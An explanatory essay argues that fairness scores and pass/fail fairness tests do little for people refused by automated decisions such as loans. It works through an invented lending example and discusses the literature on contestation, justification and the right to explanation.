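# Why a fairness score or a pass/fail fairness test is not enough for people affected by automated decisions

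## Automated decisions, fairness scores and pass/fail fairness tests

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes wholly or mainly by itself. Lenders use such systems to approve or refuse loans, employers to sift job applications, and government agencies to work out who qualifies for a benefit. The person the decision is about is called the decision subject.

These systems can treat some groups of people worse than others, so researchers have devised fairness metrics, which are formulas that compare how a system treats different groups or similar individuals. The result of such a formula is a fairness score. Often someone then compares the score with a limit and reports a pass or a fail. Developers, companies and regulators can use that result, but people disagree about whether it helps someone who has just been refused a loan or a job interview.

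### From data to decision

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three kinds of automation. In the first, programmers write software that applies rules officials have already written, such as the conditions for a benefit. In the second, a program learns to imitate judgments that people used to make, such as how they graded essays. In the third, which has no earlier rule or judgment to copy, a program searches the records of past cases for patterns that predict some outcome, and the institution acts on the prediction.

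Credit scoring predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. The lender has records of past borrowers' income, occupation, length of credit history and number of recent credit applications, and of whether they repaid. It uses these records to build a statistical model of the patterns that went along with repayment. The model may be a simple table of points or a large neural network. When a new applicant fills in the form, the system uses the model to estimate the probability that she will repay, and she gets the loan only if that probability is above a threshold.

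The lender chooses the threshold, usually for financial reasons. Suppose a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $1,500. The lender then breaks even on applicants who have a 60% chance of repaying, since 0.6 × $1,000 equals 0.4 × $1,500, and might well set the threshold there. It would then refuse an applicant with a 58% chance, even though by its own estimate she is more likely to repay than not.

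Information can affect an automated decision only if the form has a place for it. The same chapter describes an assessor who visited a sick person to determine eligibility for a state-provided caregiver. In the software's field for foot problems, the assessor entered that there were none, because the person was an amputee. A human official would have seen the absurdity at once. Similarly, a loan applicant can tell a loan officer that her credit file contains an error, but an online form may give her no place to do so.

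### What the applicant receives

In the United States, an applicant who is refused credit normally gets a letter. The *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022) is a model letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending. It tells the applicant that her application "did not score a sufficient number of points for approval" and lists four reasons: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and number of recent inquiries on her credit bureau report. She can get a free copy of that report within 60 days and dispute errors in it with the agency that compiled it. However, the letter states that this agency played no part in the decision and cannot supply the specific reasons for it. To ask about the refusal itself, she has the lender's address and telephone number.

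The reasons lenders must give are limited by design. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rule, requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons, which must be factors that the system actually scored. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short, or "age of automobile" even if the link between a car's age and creditworthiness is unclear.

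The interpretation also leaves the lender some freedom in picking the reasons. The lender may list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who scored at or just above the passing mark, or those on which she fell furthest below all applicants. The two methods could produce different lists for the same person. The sample letter includes a statement that federal law prohibits discrimination and the name of an agency that administers the law, but no fairness score.

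### Two kinds of yes or no

A lending system approves or refuses an applicant by comparing her probability of repayment with the lender's cut-off. A fairness test passes or fails the whole system by comparing its score on some metric, calculated from hundreds or thousands of decisions, with somebody's standard of fairness. Both results come from comparing a number with a threshold, which is probably why people confuse them. But the system can approve or refuse her whether or not it passes the test.

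In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. In group A, 300 people would repay a loan, and in group B, 200 would. In both groups, the system approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay, approved | 240 | 160 |
| Would repay, refused | 60 | 40 |
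| Would default, approved | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, refused | 160 | 240 |
| All approved | 280 | 220 |
| All refused | 220 | 280 |

Is this system fair? There are at least three standard ways to check.

One way is to compare how often the system makes each of two mistakes: refusing a person who would have repaid, and approving a person who goes on to default. The equalized odds metric requires each mistake to be equally common in both groups. Here the system refuses 20% of would-be repayers in group A (60 of 300) and 20% in group B (40 of 200). It also approves 20% of would-be defaulters in each group (40 of 200 in A and 60 of 300 in B). The gap between the groups is zero for both mistakes, so the system passes.

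Another check, selection-rate parity (also called statistical parity), ignores repayment and compares only how often each group is approved. The selection rate is the number of approvals divided by the number of applicants. It is 56% in group A (280 of 500) and 44% in group B (220 of 500). Exact equality is a demanding standard, so testers often borrow the four-fifths rule from American hiring rules. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender fails this test because its ratio is 44/56, or 0.79, just under the 0.80 limit.

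The third check measures the share of approved applicants who repay, known as the precision of the approvals, which should be the same in both groups. This metric is closely related to calibration, which requires that people with the same score repay equally often whatever their group. In group A, 240 of the 280 approved applicants repay, or 86%. In group B, 160 of 220 do, or 73%. There is no official limit for this gap, but a tester who allows a difference of, say, five percentage points would record a fail.

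So the same system, making the same decisions, passes one test and fails two. The results differ because the groups repay at different rates, not because anyone miscalculated. When repayment rates differ, a system generally cannot satisfy all the metrics at once.

### How much hangs on the verdict

The four-fifths rule is less mechanical than its use in software suggests. Under the EEOC text, a gap small enough to pass the rule may still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A gap large enough to fail the rule may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. The ratio is evidence about a selection procedure, and the employer can answer it by showing that the procedure is valid for the job. The rule was also written for employment, so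 the loan example applies it outside its original setting.

Its official standing has also weakened. OPM, the US government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations after a Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026 concluded that they are unlawful and unconstitutional. The EEOC also plans to rescind them. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency projected final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. It adds that the underlying statute still makes employers liable for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face falls harder on one group. In lending, Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB has stopped using disparate-impact statistics to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.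 The 0.80 line remains a convenient convention for deciding pass or fail, and the example uses it as such.

A few decisions can also change the test result. If the lender approved four more people in group B, the selection rate there would rise to 44.8%, the ratio would reach exactly 0.80, and the result would change from fail to pass. The other 276 people refused in that group would still be refused.

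Someone must also decide who belongs in which group before a fairness score can be computed. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, in *Fair Enough?* (2025), call the demand for fair algorithms "nearly meaningless" until society has made a number of such choices. Most of them work at an Italian bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, and have met the problem in practice. For example, American law forbids lenders to discriminate by age, but a tester must still decide whether to compare every year of age or three broad bands, and where any bands begin and end. A system may also treat men and women alike, and black and white applicants alike, and still treat black women much worse than white men. Checking every combination of traits can reveal this, but each added trait multiplies the combinations and leaves fewer people in each. Splitting group B by sex and three age bands would leave about 83 applicants in each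 of the six subgroups.

### One refused applicant

One person in the table belongs to group B and would have repaid, but the system refused her. Of the 280 people the lender refused in her group, 40 would have repaid, or one in seven.

She could not learn this from any of the three scores. If the system passed on error rates, that would mean only that group A applicants who would have repaid are wrongly refused just as often. Failing the four-fifths rule would not show that the lender had wronged her, because 240 of the people refused alongside her would have defaulted. *Am I Being Treated Fairly?* (Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas, 2025) makes the general point that a system can satisfy a group metric and still treat an individual unfairly. It adds that correcting a group score can also do harm. Developers sometimes adjust a system's decisions afterwards to bring the score into line,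 and an applicant cannot tell whether her decision was changed unless the provider discloses it. Metrics that compare individuals exist, but they have their own difficulties.

The lender does not know that she is one of the 40 either. A person who is refused a loan can neither repay it nor default on it, so a real lender can only estimate the "would repay, refused" row of the table, which the example treats as known.

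The mistake also doesn't mean that the lender treated her unfairly, because anyone who lends on predictions will turn away some people who would have paid. If her data were accurate and the factors defensible, she may have been unlucky. But she has a real complaint if her file contained a stranger's debts, or if "type of occupation" stood in for membership of group B. The three scores could be identical in all of these cases.

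### What she could ask for

An explanation is an account of how or why the system produced its output. She might learn from it that recent credit inquiries lowered her estimate more than anything else. A counterfactual explanation is narrower. It states which changes to her data would have changed the decision, for example that she would have received the loan with two fewer inquiries.

If she treats that as advice, she has recourse, meaning changes she can make to get a better decision next time. She stops applying for credit for a few months and then tries again. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues class recourse as a way of obtaining redress, but for her the two are very different. With recourse, the refusal is treated as correct and she has to do the work. Redress means correcting a wrong decision or compensating her for it, perhaps by giving her the loan or repaying the extra interest she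 paid a more expensive lender in the meantime.

To get redress, she would normally have to contest the decision, which means challenging it, or the rules and data behind it, to have it reviewed or reversed. She needs a ground for this, meaning a fact or norm she can cite in support. "Two of those inquiries belong to someone else with my name" is a ground. So is "a person's occupation should not count against her", though the lender will resist it harder. "One in seven of the people you refused would have repaid" is a weak ground for her own case, because the other 279 people refused could cite it just as well.

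A justification, unlike all of these, gives reasons why the decision, or the use of the system, is acceptable, and those reasons rest on norms that she can also question. The lender might argue that inquiries predict default and that it is entitled to hold a statistical pattern against an individual. She could accept the first claim and reject the second. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a coach who always picks a track team by the color of the runners' sneakers. The coach could fully explain every choice but would have no good reason for any of them. The chapter also puts the question of whether an institution should use such a system at all ahead of questions about how it treats groups. It warns that many firms find it relatively easy to equalize decisions between groups without addressing that first question.

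Finally, someone other than the people who run the system could audit it. An auditor with access to all 1,000 decisions could calculate the 0.79, and might also discover that the lender's software had been mixing up the files of people with similar names, which she could hardly learn from her own letter. The lender might then repair the system. She would benefit if she applied again, possibly without ever hearing of the audit, but her original case might stay closed.

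Suárez Ferreira and colleagues accept that trusting others to check is not wrong in itself. Patients take prescribed drugs without testing them, because the drugs meet set standards and the prescriber is qualified and accountable. Automated decisions still lack oversight of that kind, they argue, so people should have a right to find out for themselves whether a system treated them fairly, by checking and disputing its decisions and receiving justifications. They call this ascertainable fairness. The same comparison could also lead someone to conclude that society should build the missing oversight instead. There are four main views in this debate, and they disagree about what a lender still owes a loan applicant once it has shown that its system treats her group acceptably.

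## The view that a score should open a dispute in which the system must justify itself

Suárez Ferreira and colleagues hold that the lender must still argue its case to the applicant. They call a fairness score, or the pass/fail verdict derived from it, "insufficient and hard to understand" as an answer to her. But they think it is useful as grounds for a dispute in which the lender would have to justify the metric it chose, the data it used and how it reached its decision.

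Developers usually treat fairness as a property of a system. Ascertainable fairness adds an epistemic right, meaning a right to information that people can act on. A lender with an unbiased system would still deny applicants this right if they had no way to find out that the system was unbiased.

### Why the score falls short

Researchers have mostly built fairness tools for developers. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues classify eleven tools that use counterfactual explanations to look for bias. Seven serve only developers, one serves policymakers and one serves decision makers. The other two are meant for ordinary people as well. The applicant also lacks the data. She would need the lender's decisions about hundreds of strangers to compute even a simple approval rate.

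The organisation also decides what to measure. In the invented example, the lender compares group A with group B. The applicant may see herself differently, say as a woman over 50 who came to the country as an adult, and the system may treat people with that combination of traits worst of all. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues would let each person choose the attributes that define her group and run the check on those. However, she could choose only from attributes the system holds, so she could not check for disability bias if the lender never asked applicants about disability.

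A lender may also correct a group score without disclosing the change. Instead of approving four more people in group B, the lender could pass the four-fifths rule by refusing five more people in group A, which would lower that group's approval rate to 55%. The score would improve, but those five people would be refused loans they would have received under the original decisions.

### Explaining a difference and justifying it

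Suárez Ferreira and colleagues argue that when a check finds a difference between groups, an explanation cannot settle whether the difference is acceptable. To judge that, the applicant needs a justification based on norms that generally come from outside the system, such as a law or the lender's own policy.

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025), which Suárez Ferreira and Slavkovik co-wrote, gives the example of a lender who explains a refusal by saying that the system took the applicant's age into account. This may be true, and it helps the applicant understand the refusal, but it is not a valid justification under anti-discrimination law. The lender would have to add a reason, such as a policy that borrowers must be adults and must finish repaying before they retire. The applicant can then ask whether that policy is reasonable, which a list of every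 weight in the model would not have let her do.

Explanation and justification are not always easy to tell apart. Dignum and colleagues grant that the same fact can serve as either, depending on why someone offers it, and that people say "because" in both cases.

In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, Suárez Ferreira and colleagues apply the distinction to two kinds of unequal score. They argue that higher recidivism scores for African Americans are unjustified, because there is no evidence that ethnicity makes a person more likely to reoffend. They think higher diabetes risk scores for Indian Americans could be justified, because research has found that this group is more prone to the disease.

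These examples are weaker than they look because they apply different standards. The recidivism score is judged by whether ethnicity causes reoffending, but the diabetes score only by whether the group has a higher rate. If a higher rate were enough, some recidivism tools would pass too, since recorded rearrest rates can differ between groups, partly because police do not watch all neighborhoods equally. If both scores had to show causation, the diabetes score might fail, because ancestry may partly stand in for diet or income. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues are more careful in the shorter version they published in October 2025. They no longer name any ethnic group, and they say only that biased recidivism predictions "may indicate" unjustified discrimination.

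The difference between the two cases is probably how people use the score. A high diabetes score might get a patient an earlier blood test, while a high recidivism score can keep a defendant in jail. If an insurer used the same diabetes score to raise the patient's premium, the explanation of the score would stay the same, but she would have much better reason to object. So the examples support the claim that an explanation cannot settle the matter, though not quite for the reason given.

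In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that institutions should routinely give people reasons for using a system at all, in terms of the norms and values that guide it. They argue that people see a decision system as carrying out an institution's intentions, and so want to know whether an outcome was right as well as how the system produced it. A justification also helps people decide whether to contest a decision and through which channel. An institution that must supply one has to think about its accountability from the design stage onwards.

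Kolářová and Schmude argue that a good justification states its norms, includes arguments from more than one side, invites challenge, and suits the relationship between the people who give and receive it. Their example is a system for rating jobseekers' employability, which Austria's employment agency planned to use before the authorities halted it in 2020. One mock-up sheet sets out arguments for and against the claim that misclassification could harm people. Another lists the ethical principles that guided the system's development. They note that a further sheet could describe whether the system met those principles in use, which is surely what a jobseeker would most want to read.

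### The refused applicant's four tools

Ascertainable fairness would reach the applicant through four components. The details of her case are again invented.

She first uses a tool for checking predictions, which sends test applications to the lender's system, builds a copy of the system from the results, and checks for bias. The tool resubmits her application with only her occupation changed, from home care aide to office clerk, and the system approves it. Most home care aides in the area are women from group B, so she now has a ground for disputing the decision.

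Suárez Ferreira and colleagues want this tool to verify the scores that the lender reports, but it may not be able to verify all of them. Test applications show how the system responds to a form. They cannot show which real borrowers repaid, and two of the three metrics in the earlier example, equalized odds and precision, depend on that information. To check those metrics, the tool would need the lender's repayment records, which they would not require the lender to disclose.

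Another tool checks recourse, meaning what a refused applicant would have to change to be approved. Suppose the lender tells her that she would have received the loan if she earned $400 more a month. The tool compares this with what other refused applicants would need to change, and finds that similar people in group A typically needed only $150 more. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues count this as discrimination too, and point out that it can go unnoticed when the decisions look fair on the standard metrics.

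She takes these results into the dispute itself, called the contestation mechanism. Software called a ground generator, an idea from *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024), might help her put her case into words. She says that two of the credit inquiries in her file belong to someone with the same name. The lender checks, removes them and runs the application again. Her estimated chance of repaying rises from 58% to 59%, still below the 60% threshold.

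So she questions the use of her occupation. The lender replies that people with irregular hours default more often. This only explains the decision, so she asks what entitles the lender to count the pattern against her when she has a permanent contract. To answer, the lender must cite a norm. It might say it has a duty not to lend to people who are likely to fall into arrears, and that it applies one formula to everyone to treat them alike. She can dispute whether this duty exists, or whether the lender needs to know her occupation to fulfil it.

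If she and the lender still disagree, she can use the last component to report the lender to a regulator and call for an audit. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues say this step exists so that an authority can validate the decision and, if she is right, get her redress. They say it isn't meant to ascertain whether the lender treated her fairly, because she has already made up her mind about that by then. They want this channel to exist for every system, whatever level of risk the law assigns to it.

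This process would place many demands on the lender, which would have to disclose every attribute the system uses, the fairness criteria it applies and its scores on them. The lender would have to give each person an explanation and a route to recourse, and accept unlimited test applications. It would also need a way to compensate people and prevent the same error from recurring. During a dispute, it would have to reveal internal rules that affected the decision, such as random choices, deliberate preferences for a disadvantaged group, and later corrections to the system's output. The five people in group A could then learn why they lost their loans. A lender will object that unlimited test applications would let competitors copy its model and let applicants find out which false answers work.

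### What she may dispute

In an ordinary appeal, the rules are usually fixed and the person argues that someone applied them wrongly. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues would also let people challenge the rules and question whether the system is suitable for the task at all. They also list challenges about fairness. The applicant's words in the table are invented.

| What she disputes | What she might say |
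|---|---|
| The decision | "I should have received the loan." |
| The use or omission of an attribute | "You count my occupation but never asked about my savings." |
| The importance of an attribute | "Two inquiries cannot outweigh ten years of paid rent." |
| The fairness metric | "You compared error rates. You should compare approvals." |
| The fairness or validity of a prediction, explanation or recourse | "People in group A need a smaller raise than I do." |
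| A different outcome in a similar case | "My colleague has the same pay and debts, and she got the loan." |
| An error in a rule | "Your rule on irregular hours should not cover permanent contracts." |
| An internal rule that comes out in the dispute | "Why do you refuse everyone who works for my employer?" |
| The justification itself | "The duty you cite does not require this." |

These challenges could have quite different results for her. Showing that a rule contains an error might get her the loan. If she persuades the lender that it chose the wrong fairness metric, the lender may test its system differently from then on, but its decision to refuse her the loan could easily stand.

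### When the dispute is over

A dispute can end in three ways. The applicant may accept a justification as valid. She may demonstrate an error, which triggers redress. Or the two sides may disagree. After an error or a disagreement, she can still ask for an audit.

The dispute can end because she is convinced, even if her file contains a mistake. Suppose the lender truthfully tells her that its system passed a test of error rates, and she is satisfied. If a stranger's debts are in her file, they stay there. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues say that a justification should be legitimate as well as convincing, and they let her challenge its legitimacy. But the audit starts only if she complains, so once she is convinced, nobody else has cause to check.

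Kolářová and Schmude warn that an institution can tune its justifications to satisfy the reader while the system goes on discriminating, unless explanations ground those justifications in fact. People also accept information more easily when it confirms what they already think, so an applicant who trusts her bank is easier to satisfy.

Other researchers treat acceptance as the goal. Tajouri and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *Subjective fairness in algorithmic decision-support*, define fairness as subjective and propose grouping each person with others whom that person regards as similar, treating each group alike, and using explanations to convince people that the process was fair. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, judge a justification by whether the recipient agrees with it. Following the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, they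 require that agreement to be reasoned, which should rule out plain manipulation but not an honest mistake that both sides share.

People can also reject a good justification. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) notes that decision subjects may see a process as unfair even when it is fair by some objective standard, for instance because they can't understand it. The applicant needs the money, so perhaps no reason for refusing her would satisfy her. The framework handles this problem better, since she can take the disagreement to an auditor. It has no remedy when people accept a bad justification, which probably does more harm.

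Participation can also raise acceptance. Kolářová and Schmude describe a system for distributing donated food in which the people affected helped choose the priorities, such as travel time or recipients' incomes. These participants became more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere. That is a good reason to involve people early, but their acceptance does not show that a particular decision was correct.

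An older proposal does not require acceptance. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that every organisation write a compliance contract, a formal list of the rules its system must obey. Developers and lawyers collect the relevant laws, turn them into conditions a computer can check, and discuss the result with those involved, including users and regulators where possible. The organisation records the data and system version behind each decision. When someone contests a decision, the organisation checks it against the contract.

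Their example is the airline Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition authority cleared Lufthansa but did not accept that the algorithm's autonomy made any difference. A compliance contract for such a system could require it to sell out the cheaper seats before offering more expensive ones, and to keep each price range within 30% of its average for the same route and day over the previous five years.

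This would work well for one of the loan applicant's complaints and badly for the other. If the contract required every counted inquiry to match the applicant's name and date of birth, a check would find the mix-up whether or not the lender had convinced her. But if the contract permits the use of occupation, her objection to it fails. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect the method to work best where regulation is very clear. It can show that the lender followed its rules, but someone else has to ask whether the rules are good.

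Dignum and colleagues propose a different way to end the dispute, in which the two sides take turns and whoever cannot produce a strong enough argument loses. Either the lender or the applicant can then win without convincing the other. Suárez Ferreira and Slavkovik backed this rule only a month after the preprint that made the outcome depend on the person's acceptance, so they may not be strongly attached to either. The newer rule needs someone to rank the arguments. For a computer to judge the dispute, the institution would also have to list in advance the kinds of argument it allows, which would give it considerable control. Dignum and colleagues reply that people could contest the list as well.

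Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer look for a standard in norms that apply to both sides. Their tool, Algocate, lets people question a decision and receive tailored answers. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the idea with a lender that refuses an applicant because her debts exceed 45% of her income, a limit it bases on national credit regulation. She answers that she has just found a permanent job that pays more. The lender replies that the limit protects borrowers from too much debt and must apply equally to everyone. This reply rests on a public norm, but it doesn't address her point, which was that the lender should apply the same limit to her new income.

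### Who could use it, and who would build it

Suárez Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their proposal, including that people may not understand the tools. The researchers object to fairness scores partly because they are hard to understand, yet the first two components would give the applicant many more of them. If she can choose among ten metrics and fifty combinations of attributes, she can run 500 checks. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 25 of those would flag a perfectly fair system. These false alarms are tolerable if a score only opens a dispute, but she would need help to tell which results are worth disputing.

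Interviews also suggest that people need help to contest automated decisions. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) reports that Kars Alfrink and colleagues interviewed civil servants in Amsterdam who work with a public AI system, and found that contestation is difficult in practice partly because citizens struggle with the metrics used to evaluate a model. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025) asked 21 people who had rented out their homes about a system that detects illegal holiday rentals. The participants wanted other people to help them understand a decision and contest it. In *humans in the contestability loop* (2026), Schmude and colleagues describe their work on an interface for social counselors who deal with a system that detects welfare fraud. A counselor seems a more realistic user than an applicant working alone. Suárez Ferreira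 and colleagues respond to the objection that people lack the knowledge to contest decisions by arguing that a mechanism for contesting gives them power and a right that they would not otherwise have.

Kolářová and Schmude go further and hold that institutions, not the people subject to decisions, should be responsible for checking that a system is legitimate. They cite the cookie banner as a warning, because it made every website visitor responsible for protecting their own data, and many learned to click it away. They still want people to have a simple way to trigger a review, but individual complaints cannot fix a fault that runs through a whole system.

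It is also unclear who would build the tools. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues would give the two checking tools to regulators, because a lender should not supply the tool that tests it. They expect lenders to provide the contestation mechanism, but say that nobody is clearly responsible for the ground generator that would help people use it. Lenders have little reason to volunteer because, as Tajouri and colleagues point out, the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, does not explicitly require them to justify a decision. The framework also covers only fully automated decisions, so it would need changes for a lender whose staff approve the system's recommendations.

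Neither version of the paper tests the framework with real users, and no later work by the three appears to build any part of it. They say the two checking tools could be made from existing software after a good deal of improvement. The contestation mechanism, on which the rest depends, is "still unexplored" as a way to help people state a challenge and get a proper justification.

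## The view that people are owed reasons they can use

Ascertainable fairness assumes that a lender owes a refused applicant its reasons. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues for something close to that assumption. People cannot avoid dealing with some institutions, and Vredenburgh thinks they need explanations to look after their own interests there. The argument applies equally when human clerks make the decisions, though secret and complex algorithms make the problem more pressing.

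Vredenburgh uses "explanation" broadly, to include "normative explanations", which give the reasons in favor of a rule or decision. These are justifications in the sense used so far.

### Josef K. and Sarah Bax

In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, two policemen arrest Josef K. on his thirtieth birthday, and nobody can tell him the charge. He goes through the courts without learning how the proceedings work, and just before his next birthday he is killed. Vredenburgh finds his fate arbitrary because K. could not have obeyed rules he did not know, and inevitable because he had no way to contest the decision.

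Vredenburgh discusses a real case from Washington, D.C. In 2009, when only 8% of the city's eighth graders were performing at grade level in math, the city set out to improve its schools. It introduced IMPACT, a model for rating teachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex, and the firm that developed it, Mathematica Policy Research, did not disclose the details. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a math teacher whose colleagues were among them, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure that nobody could explain to them. She thought the city could hardly give a justification without an explanation.

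### The argument for a right

Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. Such limits burden decision-makers and sometimes other people, so a proposed right has to meet three conditions. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden, meaning one that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

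The interest at stake is informed self-advocacy, which consists of three abilities. Representation is the ability to get decision-makers to take a person's interests and values into account, for instance when they write the rules. A bank's customers have no claim to an equal say in its lending rules, but they often know their own interests better than the bank does. Agency is the ability to plan under known rules, as when someone spends several years getting the qualifications for a job. Accountability is the ability to have mistakes and unfairness corrected afterwards. Planning depends on accountability, because nobody has much reason to spend two years building up a credit record if a clerical error could ruin it and the lender would refuse to fix it.

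These abilities matter most in institutions that people cannot avoid, such as the courts and the tax office. Vredenburgh also includes private institutions that distribute goods people can hardly do without. Such institutions are usually hierarchies, in which people higher up make the rules and hand out benefits and penalties, while knowledge of how the institution works is scattered among many departments. These features make self-advocacy important, because those in charge may abuse their power or misjudge what other people need. They also threaten it, because the institution's complexity makes it hard for the people affected to tell whether this has happened.

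A lender does not obviously belong in this category. If a town has six banks that judge applicants differently, a person refused by one can try the others. Vredenburgh says that personalized explanations matter less where banks use a variety of scoring models, and more where incomes are very unequal and poorer people need credit to get an education. An applicant's claim to an explanation may therefore depend partly on how many other lenders would judge her by the same score.

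### Whether evidence would be enough

The second condition, that explanations protect people better than the alternatives, is harder to meet, because a rejected person might need only evidence that something went wrong rather than an explanation. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the EEOC.

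The evidence was enough for a complaint even though nobody had explained the rejections to Behm. But Vredenburgh asks what would have happened to applicants like him whose fathers were not lawyers. Most of them would probably not have complained, because a non-expert can't easily see what is objectionable about using a particular feature. They would have needed the employer's reasons for thinking the test was relevant to the job.

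The case supports free legal help at least as well as a right to explanation. Behm's father was able to complain without the employers' reasons, and others in Kyle's position lack a lawyer. Vredenburgh gives a better example, that of employers who check applicants' credit scores. A woman who learns that she was refused a job because of her credit score has evidence, but she may not know that the employer was using the score to measure trustworthiness. Once she knows, she can reply that it is a poor measure. Kolářová and Schmude similarly hold that people need to know the rationale for a system to contest it. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, think that cases in which only an explanation would help are too rare to support a right to one.

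### What the lender would have to provide

Vredenburgh's right entitles the applicant to normative and causal explanations from the lender, both in terms of the lender's rules, and to free expert help in using them.

A rule-based normative explanation states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. Vredenburgh illustrates the need for one with the US Federal Communications Commission, which in 2017 asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality. If it had asked only whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally, many people would not have understood the question or known what to consider in answering it. US agencies therefore have to publish their reasons for a proposed rule along with the proposal. The loan applicant is in a similar position when her letter lists only "type of occupation". She can respond much better if the lender also explains its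 concerns about irregular hours and its duty to prevent arrears.

Causal explanations help people plan. They describe what generally leads borrowers to repay or default, and which of those causes the lender's rules use. A causal explanation might tell the applicant that people default less when their debts are small relative to their income, and that the lender gives this heavy weight. If she pays off a debt, both her finances and her chance of approval should improve. A counterfactual explanation might only lead her to wait until two credit inquiries drop off her file. She may then get the loan without having become any more likely to repay it. Vredenburgh thinks causal explanations also discourage people from gaming the rules.

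Causal explanations may be the most expensive part of the right to explanation. A lender's model finds patterns that correlate with repayment, but many of them don't cause it. Vredenburgh acknowledges that finding the causes would take social science research, and considers the cost tolerable without estimating it. A large bank could perhaps afford the research, but a small credit union would probably need a regulator or trade association to do it.

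Vredenburgh also argues that giving explanations cannot be too burdensome, because the law already requires them in several fields. British guidance on workplace discipline, for example, calls for clear rules and a record of the reasons for any action. American credit law is weaker support, because it requires lenders to send applicants a letter but not to explain why a factor counted against them. Lenders' ability to send these letters is therefore weak evidence that they could defend their rules without too much burden.

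### Why a fairness score is no substitute

The applicant cannot use the invented lender's 0.79 ratio for any of the three purposes. She cannot learn from it that the lender counts occupation, so she cannot object to the rule or suggest a better one. She cannot use it to plan, because it does not show her what to change in her own finances. It also does not help her find the mistake in her file, because the ratio would be the same with or without a stranger's inquiries there.

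Vredenburgh does give such numbers a role. Discrimination is hard to detect in a single case, so American employment law relies on statistical patterns, and an employer with a troubling pattern has to justify its hiring practice. Vredenburgh cites the four-fifths rule as one way to spot such a pattern. This resembles the proposal of Suárez Ferreira and colleagues, in which a score is used to start a dispute. But for credit, Vredenburgh supports an explanation after every refusal, because one loan decision usually matters more to a person than one employer's hiring decision. A refused applicant would be entitled to reasons even if the lender's ratio were 1.00.

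### Reasons for the system or for this decision

A justification can defend a system in general or the decision in one case. The explanations Vredenburgh has in mind are for individuals, but they consist mostly of general rules. Vredenburgh argues that people can usually hold an institution to account without knowing the motives behind the particular decision made about them.

The main example is an Australian algorithm for detecting welfare overpayments. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose a fruit picker earned $26,000 in thirteen fortnights, then had no work and claimed benefits for the other thirteen. The algorithm would assign him $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which he earned nothing, and might calculate that he owed the government money. When campaigners publicized the method, people could see why their debt notices were wrong,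 even though nobody had explained their individual cases.

This worked because the mistake was in the rule, but the loan applicant's problem is a mistake in her file. She could know exactly how the lender counts inquiries, and agree with it, without discovering that two of the inquiries in her file are somebody else's. To find that out, she needs to see the data the lender used about her. So knowing the general rules is enough for some of the complaints that Vredenburgh wants people to be able to make, but not all of them.

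Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, focuses more on the system. Governments and companies increasingly use AI to govern people, which for Lazar means deciding and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. He argues that they may use this power only within limits and with the public's authorization, and that the public must be able to tell whether they meet those conditions. He imagines a town that appoints 100 special constables to deal with litter, but selects them in secret and keeps no record. If a constable orders a passer-by to pick something up, the passer-by cannot check the constable's authority. Lazar concludes that the town has not given the constables any authority.

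On this view, those who govern owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the people they make decisions about. They don't have to explain every decision, as long as they can when asked. Lazar says the right level of explanation depends on the stakes and on what is feasible, but he concentrates on whole systems. He also thinks that if a decision was right on its merits, the person affected will often have no valid complaint, but that everyone else can still complain that the institution used its power illegitimately.

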